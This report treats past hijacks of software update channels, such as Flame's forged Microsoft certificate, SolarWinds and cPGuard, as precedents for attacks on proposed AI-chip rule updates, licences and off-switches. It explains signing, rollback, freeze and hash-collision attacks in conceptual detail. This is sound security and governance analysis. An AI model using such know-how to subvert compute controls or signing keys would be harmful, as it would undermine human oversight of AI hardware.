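# Hijacked software update channels as precedents for attacks on AI chip policy updates

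## How updates reach a machine and where they can be hijacked

A software update channel is everything between a vendor's source code and a customer's machine that the vendor uses to install new code or settings. It includes the computers that build the software, the keys that sign it, the servers that distribute it, and the check the customer's machine runs before installing it. Phones, laptops, servers and routers all depend on such channels. A hijack is the use of an update channel by someone who has no right to it. Several times since 2012, attackers have hijacked a trusted vendor's channel to send their own code, mostly to spy on the vendor's customers and once, in the 2017 NotPetya attack, to destroy their systems.

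Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would create a new channel of this kind. The specialised chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI systems would enforce rules on their own use. Authorised parties could change these rules after the chips are sold, through what is called a policy update. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would add a tamper-protected unit to the chip to check and enforce the rules. Because flexHEG is still a proposal, evidence about how an attacker might hijack its updates comes from ordinary software.

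### From source code to installation

Suppose a vendor finds a fault in version 4.1 of a program and wants to install version 4.2 on a million machines. A programmer corrects the source code, the human-readable text of the program. A dedicated computer called a build server then compiles the source code into the package of machine code that customers run. Very few people could tell by reading the package whether it matches the source, so a change made at this stage is hard to notice.

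Next the vendor computes the package's hash. A hash function H turns a file m of any length into a short string H(m) of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated hash, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who has the right hash can therefore check whether a file is the right one. But the hash does not show where the file came from, because an attacker can compute the hash of a malicious package just as easily. In 2026 attackers altered files on the servers of AOMEI, a maker of backup software, so that customers' machines received the address of a malicious package and a matching hash. The package passed validation, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026).

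A digital signature ties the file to its origin. The vendor generates a matching pair of numbers, a secret signing key and a public key, and uses the signing key and H(m) to compute a signature s. Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, H(m), s), which succeeds only if somebody used the matching signing key on that exact hash. Cooper, Regenscheid and Souppaya (2018), in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, explain that this proves who signed the code and that nobody has modified it since. It gives no evidence on whether the code was harmless when it was signed.

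A machine also needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. It is issued by a certificate authority, whose own keys usually come preinstalled with the operating system. The authority signs a hash of the certificate's contents, so a weak hash function lets a forger transfer a genuine signature to a false certificate. The makers of the spy program Flame did this to pass their code off as Microsoft's.

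The vendor uploads the signed package to its delivery servers, which often belong to a hosting company, along with the update metadata, small files that list the current version, its location and its hash. A program on the customer's machine, called the updater, contacts those servers every few hours or days and reads the metadata. Because 4.2 is newer than the installed 4.1, it downloads the package, normally over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that web browsers use. A well-designed updater checks the hash, the signature and the certificate before it installs the package, often with administrator rights and without anyone monitoring the process.

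HTTPS cannot replace signature checks because it authenticates the server but not the file it sends. In August 2026, attackers rerouted internet traffic meant for Softaculous, whose Virtualizor panel runs virtual servers for hosting companies. They held part of that traffic for about 33 hours and obtained a valid HTTPS certificate, so customers' machines raised no warning. Virtualizor's updater did not check signatures and installed the attackers' package, according to Xakep's *BGP-атака позволила распространить вредоносные обновления Virtualizor* (2026).

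### Firmware and the start of trust

Chips run their own software, called firmware. NIST defines it as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Firmware starts before the operating system, and security programs that run on the operating system can inspect little of it.

Secure boot checks firmware every time a device starts, so that the device runs only code with an acceptable signature. It begins at the hardware root of trust, the key or circuit that the device relies on without further proof. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes how the root of trust checks the first piece of firmware. Each piece then usually checks the next before handing over control. If the maker put the wrong key in the root of trust, or an attacker can replace the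 key, all the later checks can pass malicious code.

An attacker can also make a device return to an old version with a known fault, which is called a rollback attack. This requires no forgery. Version 4.1 in the example was a genuine release, and its signature remains valid after the vendor discovers the fault. The usual protection is an anti-rollback counter, a number in the hardware that can only go up. The device refuses any version below that number.

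Attestation lets people check remotely which code a device is running. The device signs a report of that code with a key that the manufacturer sealed inside the hardware. A cloud customer, or conceivably a regulator, could use the report to find out whether a particular chip had installed the latest update.

A careful device, then, installs a package m with version number v and signature s only if

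Verify(k, H(m), s) succeeds for some key k in K, and v ≥ c,

where K is the set of public keys that the device accepts and c is the current value of its counter. The version number has to sit inside m, so that the signature covers it.

### Five points of control

Someone controls each term of that rule. NIST's bulletin on code signing (2018) separates the roles of developer, signer and verifier, which correspond to the build system, the signing authority and the check on the device. An update channel can also be controlled through the servers that deliver the package and through the power to decide whose signatures the device accepts.

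The build system, which includes the stored source code and the machines that compile it, determines what m contains. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a framework for software integrity, distinguishes source integrity, meaning that the source is what its producer intended, from build integrity, meaning that the package comes from that source, unmodified. An attacker inside the build system doesn't need to steal a key, because the vendor will sign the tampered package. This happened at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. Intruders inserted a backdoor on the build server and the company sent it out in routine updates, according to *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

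The signing authority determines which packages get a valid signature. It includes the signing key, the equipment that stores it, the certificate authorities, and every person and account able to request a signature. CISA lists self-signed certificates, broken signing systems, and misconfigured account access among the weaknesses that attackers exploit in signing. An intruder who can log in as the person who submits packages for signing may be able to get a malicious package signed without access to the key.

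Delivery servers and metadata determine which package reaches which machine, and when. If the device checks packages properly, an attacker who takes over the servers cannot pass off a forged package but can still withhold a real one. CISA warns that attackers may deliberately keep an update from customers so that a known weakness stays open. Control of the servers is enough to get a forged package installed if the device's check is poor. In November 2026, an attacker used a "key" that gave access to the storage from which customers' machines fetched updates for cPGuard, a security suite for web servers. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026), published two days later, reported that about 2,950 servers installed a fake update in just over 70 minutes and ran it with full rights.

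A vendor can write a device's update check badly or leave it out. In 2025, attackers got into the systems of the hosting provider for the text editor Notepad++ and redirected some update requests to their own servers. *Backdoor in Notepad++* (Schneier, 2026) relays the finding that they chose this target because its older versions verified updates weakly. For firmware, the check should cover the owner's consent as well as the update's origin. According to TechTarget's account of NIST's firmware guidelines, the manufacturer authenticates an update and the device's owner authorises it. This arrangement would be harder to apply to a governed AI chip, because the rules restrict the owner.

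Control over K is the power to change who may sign. Keys leak, companies merge and staff leave, so a device with a long working life needs a way to add and retire keys, which is itself a kind of update. *Signed Capsule Update*, a guide to the open-source firmware code base EDK II, classes the database used to check firmware signatures as policy, which the manufacturer provides and the device stores in its flash memory. An attacker who can write to that list has little need to attack the other four points. They can add their own key, then build, sign and serve whatever they like, and the device will accept it because it is applying its rule correctly. They can also delete the vendor's key to stop the vendor from sending a repair. None of the eight attacks in the table below worked this way, so the historical record is thinnest at the point that chips with changeable rules would probably use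 more than a laptop does.

### Hijack, misuse and accident

A harmful update can also come from someone authorized to send it. The cPGuard attack was a hijack, in which an outsider used a stolen access key to send code that the company had not written and did not want sent. Misuse is harmful use of an update channel by its rightful holder. The nearest example in CISA's guide involves phones that a US manufacturer sold in 2016, which sent records of calls and texts to a foreign server every 72 hours because of software from the manufacturer's supplier. CISA does not specify whether that software came with the phones or in a later update. An accident is a faulty update sent in good faith, such as the defective configuration file that the security firm CrowdStrike distributed on 19 July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate.

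The CrowdStrike file contained settings for a program already on the machines, and a policy update would also carry settings. Changing settings can do as much damage as changing the program's code.

These causes call for different remedies. Better protection of signing keys helps against hijacks but not against a rightful holder who wants to do harm. To guard against that holder, the customer needs a veto or a rule that several independent parties must sign each update. Neither would reliably have caught the CrowdStrike file, which called for testing and a gradual release. It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of event has taken place. CISA's guide lists a 2017 case in which an intelligence service was using Kaspersky, a foreign antivirus vendor, for spying. The guide's wording leaves open whether the company knew, and Kaspersky has denied helping any government to spy.

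### Why attackers want the channel

CISA gives two reasons why organisations are so exposed. Many products need high privileges, and some request more than they need at installation, which customers tend to accept. The products also contact the vendor frequently, so the organisation's defences must let that traffic through. An attacker who controls the channel therefore gets past the firewall with administrator rights, and can use the next update to get back in if the victim expels them.

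Vendors and security professionals also tell everyone to install updates promptly. The advice is right, because unpatched faults cause a great deal of harm, but it trains people to approve updates without checking them. NIST attributes the success of such attacks to the "implicit trust" in legitimate channels, in a report quoted by ITPro's *Software supply chain attacks are rife*.

Update channels also attract attackers because they reach many machines, even when the attacker wants only a few victims. In 2019, Kaspersky found a backdoored version of ASUS's update program on more than 57,000 of its customers' machines and estimated about a million infections in all. The attackers' target list contained about 600 network addresses, according to BetaNews' *ASUS Live Update Utility hacked to deliver ShadowHammer backdoor malware* (2019).

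It is now less clear how much effort it takes to hijack an update channel. CISA wrote in 2021 that software supply chain attacks typically require strong technical skill and long commitment, and the SolarWinds intruders stayed in the company's network for months. The cPGuard attacker went from first probe to fake update in about ten hours. OPSShield, which makes cPGuard, attributes the speed to AI tools, but this is a guess, and the company still does not know how the attacker got the access key. The cPGuard attack was also simpler, since it replaced a file on a server, while the SolarWinds intruders hid a backdoor in a large program under development. An attack may take this little effort only when customers' machines accept whatever the vendor's server offers.

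The failed control points below come from published accounts, some more certain than others. The M.E.Doc entry is among the less certain. CNCF's *NotPetya*, a short entry in a catalogue of supply chain compromises, describes the update server as infected but the source repository and signing keys as only probably compromised.

| Case | Year discovered | Failed control point | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
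| Flame | 2012 | Signing authority (forged certificate) | Espionage |
| M.E.Doc | 2017 | Delivery servers; probably build system and signing authority | Destruction |
| CCleaner | 2017 | Build system | Espionage on selected technology firms |
| ASUS Live Update | 2019 | Signing authority; delivery servers | Access to about 600 chosen machines |
| SolarWinds Orion | 2020 | Build system | Espionage on government and company networks |
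| Notepad++ | 2025 | Delivery servers; check on the device | Access to selected users' machines |
| AOMEI Backupper | 2026 | Delivery servers and metadata; check on the device | Remote access to machines that checked in |
| cPGuard | 2026 | Delivery servers (stolen access key) | Theft of passwords and keys |

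## How the rules on AI chips would be updated

Each attack in the table went through a channel that delivers software to ordinary computers. A channel for AI chips would deliver the rules that determine what a chip's owner may compute, and the complete version has been proposed but not built. Three linked papers from April 2025, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, describe it most fully. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview and credits the original concept to its co-author David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher.

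### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

In the flexHEG design, an AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer placed between the chip and everything outside, where it can read the data and instructions passing between them. The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, and it blocks any operation that would break them.

Suppose a rule forbids training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The work is spread over thousands of chips, so their guarantee processors have to compute the total together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that each processor count its own chip's operations and attach its log to any data it sends. The receiving processor copies the new entries into its own log. The log needs a separate entry for each chip, because a single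 running total would count some work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single counter on A would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. Once the entries add up to the limit, the processors halt the run. The limit could be one number in a settings file, so a policy update might change only that number.

The enclosure prevents the owner from cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit. Sensors detect a break-in, for example through a wire mesh whose resistance changes when cut, and the device then erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues want the tamper response to work separately from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A malicious policy update then could not blow the fuses, although it could still make the guarantee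 processor block the chip. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

They also estimate that if manufacturers built the design into the chips themselves, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Replacing the network card, which handles a chip's traffic with the rest of the data centre, could be faster.

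### Signatures from several parties

A phone accepts new firmware if the manufacturer has signed it. Petrie and Aarne keep this check but require valid signatures from at least k of n named parties, so that no single party can impose restrictions on everyone else.

Their algorithm takes the new firmware, the signatures that came with it, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number k. Each signature is labelled with its signer's identity. The guarantee processor computes the SHA-256 hash of the firmware and then goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips any whose signer is missing from the table or has already been counted. Otherwise it looks up the signer's public key, checks the signature against the hash, and counts the signer if the check succeeds. It accepts the firmware as soon as the count reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

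With k = 3 and n = 5, firmware might arrive with five signatures and still fail. Suppose A and B have signed it properly, A has signed it twice, an outsider has added a signature, and C's signature belongs to an earlier release. The processor counts A and B once each, skips the outsider, and finds that C's signature does not match the hash. The count is two, so it rejects the update. In symbols, it accepts firmware m only if

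#{i in A : Verify(p_i, H(m), s_i) succeeds} ≥ k,

where A is now the set of authorised signers, p_i is signer i's public key and s_i is the signature supplied in that signer's name. Here k is a number of signers, whereas in the rule for a single vendor it stood for a key.

The published pseudocode does not compare version numbers, so on its own it would accept an old release with k genuine signatures, allowing a rollback attack. Petrie and Aarne address this separately by listing rollback protection among the features the guarantee processor needs.

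They suggest requiring different numbers of signers for different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a parameter file if the new values stay within a specified range. For example, three of five signers could move the training limit between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, but changing the code that reads the limit might take four. The range matters because a training limit of zero would stop work as effectively as malicious code.

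An update could also change who approves the next one, by replacing the table of signers or the logic that counts their signatures. Any group that gathers enough signatures for one such update can remove all the other signers and then approve every later update alone. Petrie and Aarne do not propose a specific threshold for changing the signers.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the signers be a small set of major states or blocs, whose public keys the factory would load into each guarantee processor. In their basic version, all of these approvers must sign every rule change. This gives each state a veto over rules aimed at it, such as one that slows a type of chip used mainly in that country. It also makes rules slow to change, since a new restriction has to wait until the approver least worried about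 the risk agrees. Requiring only k of the n approvers to sign would be quicker, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a rule.

### Licences that force an update

Signature checks keep out unauthorised rules, but they cannot make an owner install authorised ones. This is a problem if the rules are meant to bind the owner, who can decline to update. If a company only wants to prove how it has used its chips, declining does not matter, because the attestation shows which version of the rules was running.

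Petrie and Aarne would prevent this with licences that each let a chip run for a limited time and specify a minimum version number. The guarantee processor stops the AI chip if its licence has run out or requires a later version than the one installed. An owner who dislikes version 8 of the rules can continue with version 7 until the current licence runs out. The next licence requires version 8, and the chip stops until the owner installs it.

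The licence has to expire because the owner controls what reaches the chip. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner could block any "stop" signal, so withholding a renewal is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Blocking a licence only makes the chip stop sooner. The disadvantage is that honest owners also depend on someone continuing to issue and deliver licences.

Licences and updates can travel by any route, because the device checks their signatures whoever delivers them. A courier could carry them on a memory stick to an air-gapped site, which has no outside network connection. Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, links that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. A data centre could then receive frequent licences without creating a path for secrets to leak out.

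The length of a licence determines how long an owner can ignore a new rule. A three-month licence allows up to three months' delay, but a very short one burdens operators more. The device also needs a trustworthy way to measure time. If it counts the chip's clock cycles instead of using a real clock, the owner could leave the chip idle and save its unused allowance for later.

Aarne and Petrie describe a similar scheme in which each update expires after a set period, such as three months, or about one month for the first releases, when bugs are more likely. The device then locks down or reverts to restrictive baseline rules that nobody can revoke. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement, every device would lock at once, so a smaller group of them, such as a majority, could extend the current version.

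A state could exploit extensions by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for use in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. This is a freeze attack, and a rightful signer could carry it out without hijacking anything. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, but would also make it easier for a few approvers to gain leverage by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie also suggest storing each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that it cannot issue two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

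### Rules that change every ten minutes

Two months before the papers appeared, Dalrymple (2025) proposed a much faster channel in *flexHEG*, a short conference talk. He wanted policies to be updatable "like every 10 minutes maybe" so that governments could use the chips to respond to an AI emergency. Broadcasts would carry the signed rules, and isolated sites could receive them through a data diode.

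Dalrymple combined this speed with limits on the people setting the rules. Policies would be partly public, and the authorities would have no secret way to shut down an owner's work. No future update could let anyone use the device to covertly read or alter the owner's data. The signers could also change the rules for choosing signers, so a scheme could begin with one government and later include several without new hardware. Some updates could permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy.

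Governments could not discuss, test and approve a new rule in ten minutes, so an update channel that fast would need either emergency rules that they had approved in advance or machines that signed automatically. Automatic signing would weaken the protection that several signers provide, since an intruder would only have to control their machines. A ten-minute release would also leave no time to try an update on a few chips first.

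The limits may also be harder to build than the fast channel. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early devices most likely could not restrict the content of future updates. Engineers would first have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language, then enforce the definitions in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could later repair. They also expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections and a register of owners and locations. Petrie and colleagues think it is probably best to leave out forced updates if chip owners want a guarantee that no later rule will make their chips report to an authority.

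### Licensing through firmware that chips already run

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a simpler scheme that a manufacturer could deliver to chips already sold. The chip must check its firmware at startup, block older versions, and have some permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's documentation for the H100, a widely used AI chip, describes the first two features. Petrie infers that the H100 must also have the third, although he could not tell how much of that memory was free.

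Each licence is a small signed file that specifies one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, a little under a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. At startup, the chip checks that the licence is meant for it, that the licence number is higher than any already used, that the allowance is plausible, and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then records the number to prevent reuse and counts down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts until it finds another licence.

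The regulator's public key is stored inside the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key could therefore replace the regulator's key with another or remove the licence check. Petrie warns that an attacker might steal the signing key or get an employee to add a backdoor. He also notes that a single faulty firmware release could remain exploitable on any chip whose owner has not installed a later version.

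These licences can only let a chip run or let it stop. Finer rules would require another firmware update from the manufacturer. Nvidia has restricted how its products are used before, when it limited cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler, since the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. He estimated that a basic version would take three months to develop and a more robust one six.

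Owners would still have to install the update. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments could require it or make it a condition of easier access to more chips. An owner with the right equipment might also disrupt a chip's power supply just as the chip checks a signature, but doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult.

### Off-switches inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the check from firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a minor but essential function, such as routing data. Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authorising body. The body returns a licence signed for that number, and the block checks it against a public key built into its circuitry. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, which starts at zero when the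 chip powers on and falls with every operation.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie estimates that each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100.

Nobody can change the built-in public key after manufacture, so an intruder cannot add a key to the chip, but the authorising body also cannot replace the public key if the matching signing key is stolen. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate in using the signing keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys. His calculations assume a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for each block, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Unless one signature could cover many blocks, the authorising body could hardly keep its signing keys offline.

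The off-switch gives or withholds permission but contains no rules about workloads, and Petrie leaves open how the authorising body would decide. The chip must also send out the random numbers before it can receive a licence, so a one-way link would not be enough. He describes a variant that uses a counter instead of random numbers, which might let the body prepare licences in advance.

### Checking where a chip is

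Location checks require much less of a chip. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot speed it up. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

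A flexHEG device could restrict itself when it cannot confirm that it is in an allowed place. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever runs the trusted servers could then shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. Software that only reports a location to an inspector does not give anyone this power.

### What exists and what the law requires

By early December 2026, only two of these mechanisms were in use, and neither publicly offered an outsider a way to change a chip's rules or stop the chip without the owner's cooperation. Nvidia has argued publicly against building kill switches into its chips.

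| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 | Can an outsider change the chip's rules? | Can an outsider stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed vendor firmware | Deployed | The vendor can issue new firmware, but the owner has to install it | Only through firmware that the owner installs |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Deployed; Nvidia will require it of some foreign cloud providers | No, it only reads data | No |
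| Chip Security Act | Bill, not yet passed | No such requirement in the quoted committee text | No such requirement in the quoted committee text |
| Licensing through firmware | Proposed in 2024 | Only through new firmware from the manufacturer | Yes, by withholding licences |
| Embedded off-switches | Proposed in 2025 | No | Yes, by withholding licences |
| flexHEG | Proposed in 2025 | Yes, with enough signatures | Yes, by withholding licences or letting the rules expire |

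Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program on their servers, which reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays. The program does not set rules for the chip, but it needs updates, so it has an ordinary software update channel.

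On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that the company will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance, and TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not given a start date. The requirement is a supplier's condition, whereas the US Commerce Department's rules on remote access to AI chips, in force since 19 November, are law. Those rules restrict whom cloud companies may serve but add nothing to the chips.

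The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a security mechanism for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post whose author says they have no legal experience, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The mechanism may use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic on-site audits also qualify.

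The bill had not passed, but its prospects had improved. On the morning of 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that one advocate put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures becoming law at up to 65%. That day Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to the reporter Maggie Eastland. They said the chip bills had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the planned requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the committee's definition survives, the Commerce Department could accept regular audits, and no chip would have to receive new rules.

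## Flame and the forged Microsoft certificate

A governed chip would accept new rules from anyone who could produce the right signatures, and its vendor may not know everyone who can. In May 2012, researchers discovered Flame, a spy program that had spread between Windows machines disguised as a security update, with a signature that traced back to Microsoft. As far as anyone has established, its makers did this without stealing a Microsoft signing key or breaking into Microsoft's update servers.

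### How Flame posed as Windows Update

Flame logged keystrokes, copied documents and Skype conversations, and could record from a computer's microphone and webcam. *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (Fillinger and Stevens) reports that Flame had been active since at least 2010. Most infections were in Iran, and the targets included government-related organisations, companies, educational institutions and individuals. The experts who analysed the malware were nearly certain that a state had built it. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, described it as a joint American and Israeli operation.

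The operators kept the number of infections small. Flame did not spread automatically, which Schneier (2012) attributed to the operators wanting to target it better and avoid detection for longer. Microsoft (2012) told customers that the vast majority of them were not at risk, but warned that less sophisticated attackers could use some of the same techniques more widely.

Flame could spread across a local network from one infected computer. Windows machines can search their network for a proxy, a computer that relays web traffic for others. The infected computer answered that search and began to receive other computers' requests to Windows Update. HTTPS should have exposed the impersonation, but the updater would fall back to unencrypted HTTP. The infected computer then offered its own package as a Windows security patch. The receiving computer checked the package's signature, traced it to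 Microsoft and installed the package.

### A licence that could sign code

Windows checks a signature by following a chain of certificates up to a trusted root. One branch under Microsoft's root belonged to Terminal Services, a product that lets people work on a Windows server from other computers. A company that bought it had to activate a licence server, which sent Microsoft a public key. An automated service sent back a certificate for that key.

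Microsoft intended these certificates only for checking licence servers. But the authority that issued them could also certify keys for signing code, and the certificates it gave to customers did not exclude that use. A customer could therefore sign a program with the key from its own licence server, and Windows XP would accept the program as Microsoft's. This made K, the set of public keys that a device accepts, much larger than the set of keys Microsoft used for its own software.

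Windows Vista and later versions rejected the same certificates, according to Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012). Each certificate contained a field called Microsoft Hydra, marked "critical". Software must reject a certificate if it cannot process a critical field, and the Windows code that checks signatures could not process this one. To reach newer machines, Flame's makers needed a certificate without the field. The licensing service did not issue such certificates, and deleting the field from a genuine one would have changed its hash and invalidated the signature.

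### Two certificates with one hash

They solved this with a hash collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. A signature on one file is therefore also valid for the other.

If a notary certified documents by signing a ten-digit checksum of the text, a fraudster could write a harmless letter and a deed transferring someone's house, then add meaningless characters to both until their checksums matched. Once the notary signed the letter's checksum, the fraudster could attach that signature to the deed.

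Collisions exist for every hash function, since there are more possible files than hashes. The licensing service used MD5, a function from 1991 with 128-bit hashes. Finding an MD5 collision by trial and error takes around 2^64 attempts, but in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a much faster method. It worked only for files that were identical apart from a short stretch of random-looking data, so it was of little use to a forger. In 2007 Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptanalyst, and two colleagues removed that restriction with the chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks any two beginnings, P and P′, and computes extra data C and C′ such that

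H(P‖C‖S) = H(P′‖C′‖S)

for every common ending S, where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. In the notary's case, P is the letter and P′ is the deed.

The method depends on MD5 reading a file in 512-bit blocks and updating a 128-bit running value after each one. If two files reach the same running value and continue identically, they end with the same hash. The attacker first tries many short additions to both files until their running values differ in a convenient pattern. The attacker then adds pairs of specially computed blocks, four in Flame's case, to cancel the difference step by step.

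The attackers' P was the beginning of a genuine licensing certificate, and P′ was the beginning of a false one. In the false certificate, they put the random-looking data in an obsolete field that Windows ignored, and made that field long enough to contain the fields that followed, including Microsoft Hydra. The two certificates could then end in the same way, but Windows treated the ending of the false one as part of the ignored field.

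The attackers also had to predict what the licensing service would write in the genuine certificate, including its validity dates and serial number. The serial number combined a running count of certificates with the number of milliseconds since the server had started. Anyone could learn both values by requesting a certificate, but the final request had to reach the server in exactly the right millisecond. Sotirov's *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* estimates that the many failed attempts made this 10 to 100 times as costly as an attack that he, Stevens and others demonstrated in 2008. The 2008 attack used an MD5 collision to create a false certificate authority that all web browsers accepted.

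### What the collision cost

Only the forged certificate has survived, not the file it was made to collide with. Stevens, in *Counter-cryptanalysis* (2013), showed from the certificate alone that its makers had used a hash collision. Only a few differences between blocks are known to be useful for such attacks. His program tries each one, reconstructs what the missing file's block would have been, and checks whether the two files' running hash values match. It found all four of Flame's collision blocks in 0.03 seconds.

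The method did not match any published one. CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens works, concluded in 2012 that Flame's design was partly based on "world-class cryptanalysis". But when Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed the attack, they found clear evidence of expertise and no sign of techniques superior to the public ones. They estimated that one collision required about 2^49.3 MD5 computations, or 40,000 hours on a single processor core. The best published method needed about 2^44.55, roughly a 27th as many. Finishing an attempt in three days would have taken about 560 cores, which they consider large but not unreasonable even for an academic research group. They suspect that the makers cared more about having a working attack than an efficient one.

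These figures are for a single collision, and nobody outside the operation knows how many collisions the attackers had to compute. Fillinger and Stevens also report a reviewer's argument for an upper limit on the attackers' resources. A general search would have needed no new cryptanalysis but about 2^64.85 computations, some 48,000 times as many. The attackers would probably not have developed a new method if they had been able to do that many.

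### Why one neglected branch was enough

Microsoft knew that MD5 was weak and had been moving new signatures to stronger hash functions since at least 2008, but it overlooked the licensing service. The false certificate's validity period began in February 2010. Windows also still accepted MD5 signatures because a lot of older software carried them. Stevens points out that the original signer cannot replace all these old signatures, and that a machine checking one cannot determine whether it is old or a recent forgery.

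A stronger hash function or unpredictable serial numbers on the licensing branch would have protected Vista and later versions. To protect Windows XP as well, Microsoft would have had to bar the licensing authority from certifying code-signing keys or put that authority under a root that Windows did not trust.

After the forged certificate was discovered, Microsoft released an emergency update on 3 June 2012 for all supported versions of Windows, revoking trust in three licensing authority certificates (Microsoft, 2012). This invalidated every certificate issued under those authorities, including the forged one. Microsoft then moved licensing to a separate root and used SHA-1, a stronger hash function than MD5. In 2017, a team that included Stevens published a collision for SHA-1 as well.

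Microsoft planned to strengthen Windows Update once most customers had installed the first fix, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In July, Microsoft's *Unauthorized Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2012) announced that a routine review had found more of the company's certificate authorities that did not follow its recommended secure storage practices. Microsoft knew of no misuse but withdrew trust from them too.

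### When attackers steal the key

Stealing a signing key requires no cryptanalysis. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked company data, including two code-signing certificates and their signing keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because Microsoft exempts certain older certificates to keep older hardware working. Within days, researchers found hacking tools that carried Nvidia's signature. The certificates were for Windows software, and nobody has publicly shown that the group also obtained the key for Nvidia's chip firmware.

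In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens, which a mail server accepts as proof that a user has already logged in. The group used the tokens to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft had created the key for consumer accounts, but its mail service also accepted it for the accounts of companies and governments. Flame had exploited the same kind of mistake in Windows, which accepted a licensing certificate as permission to sign code.

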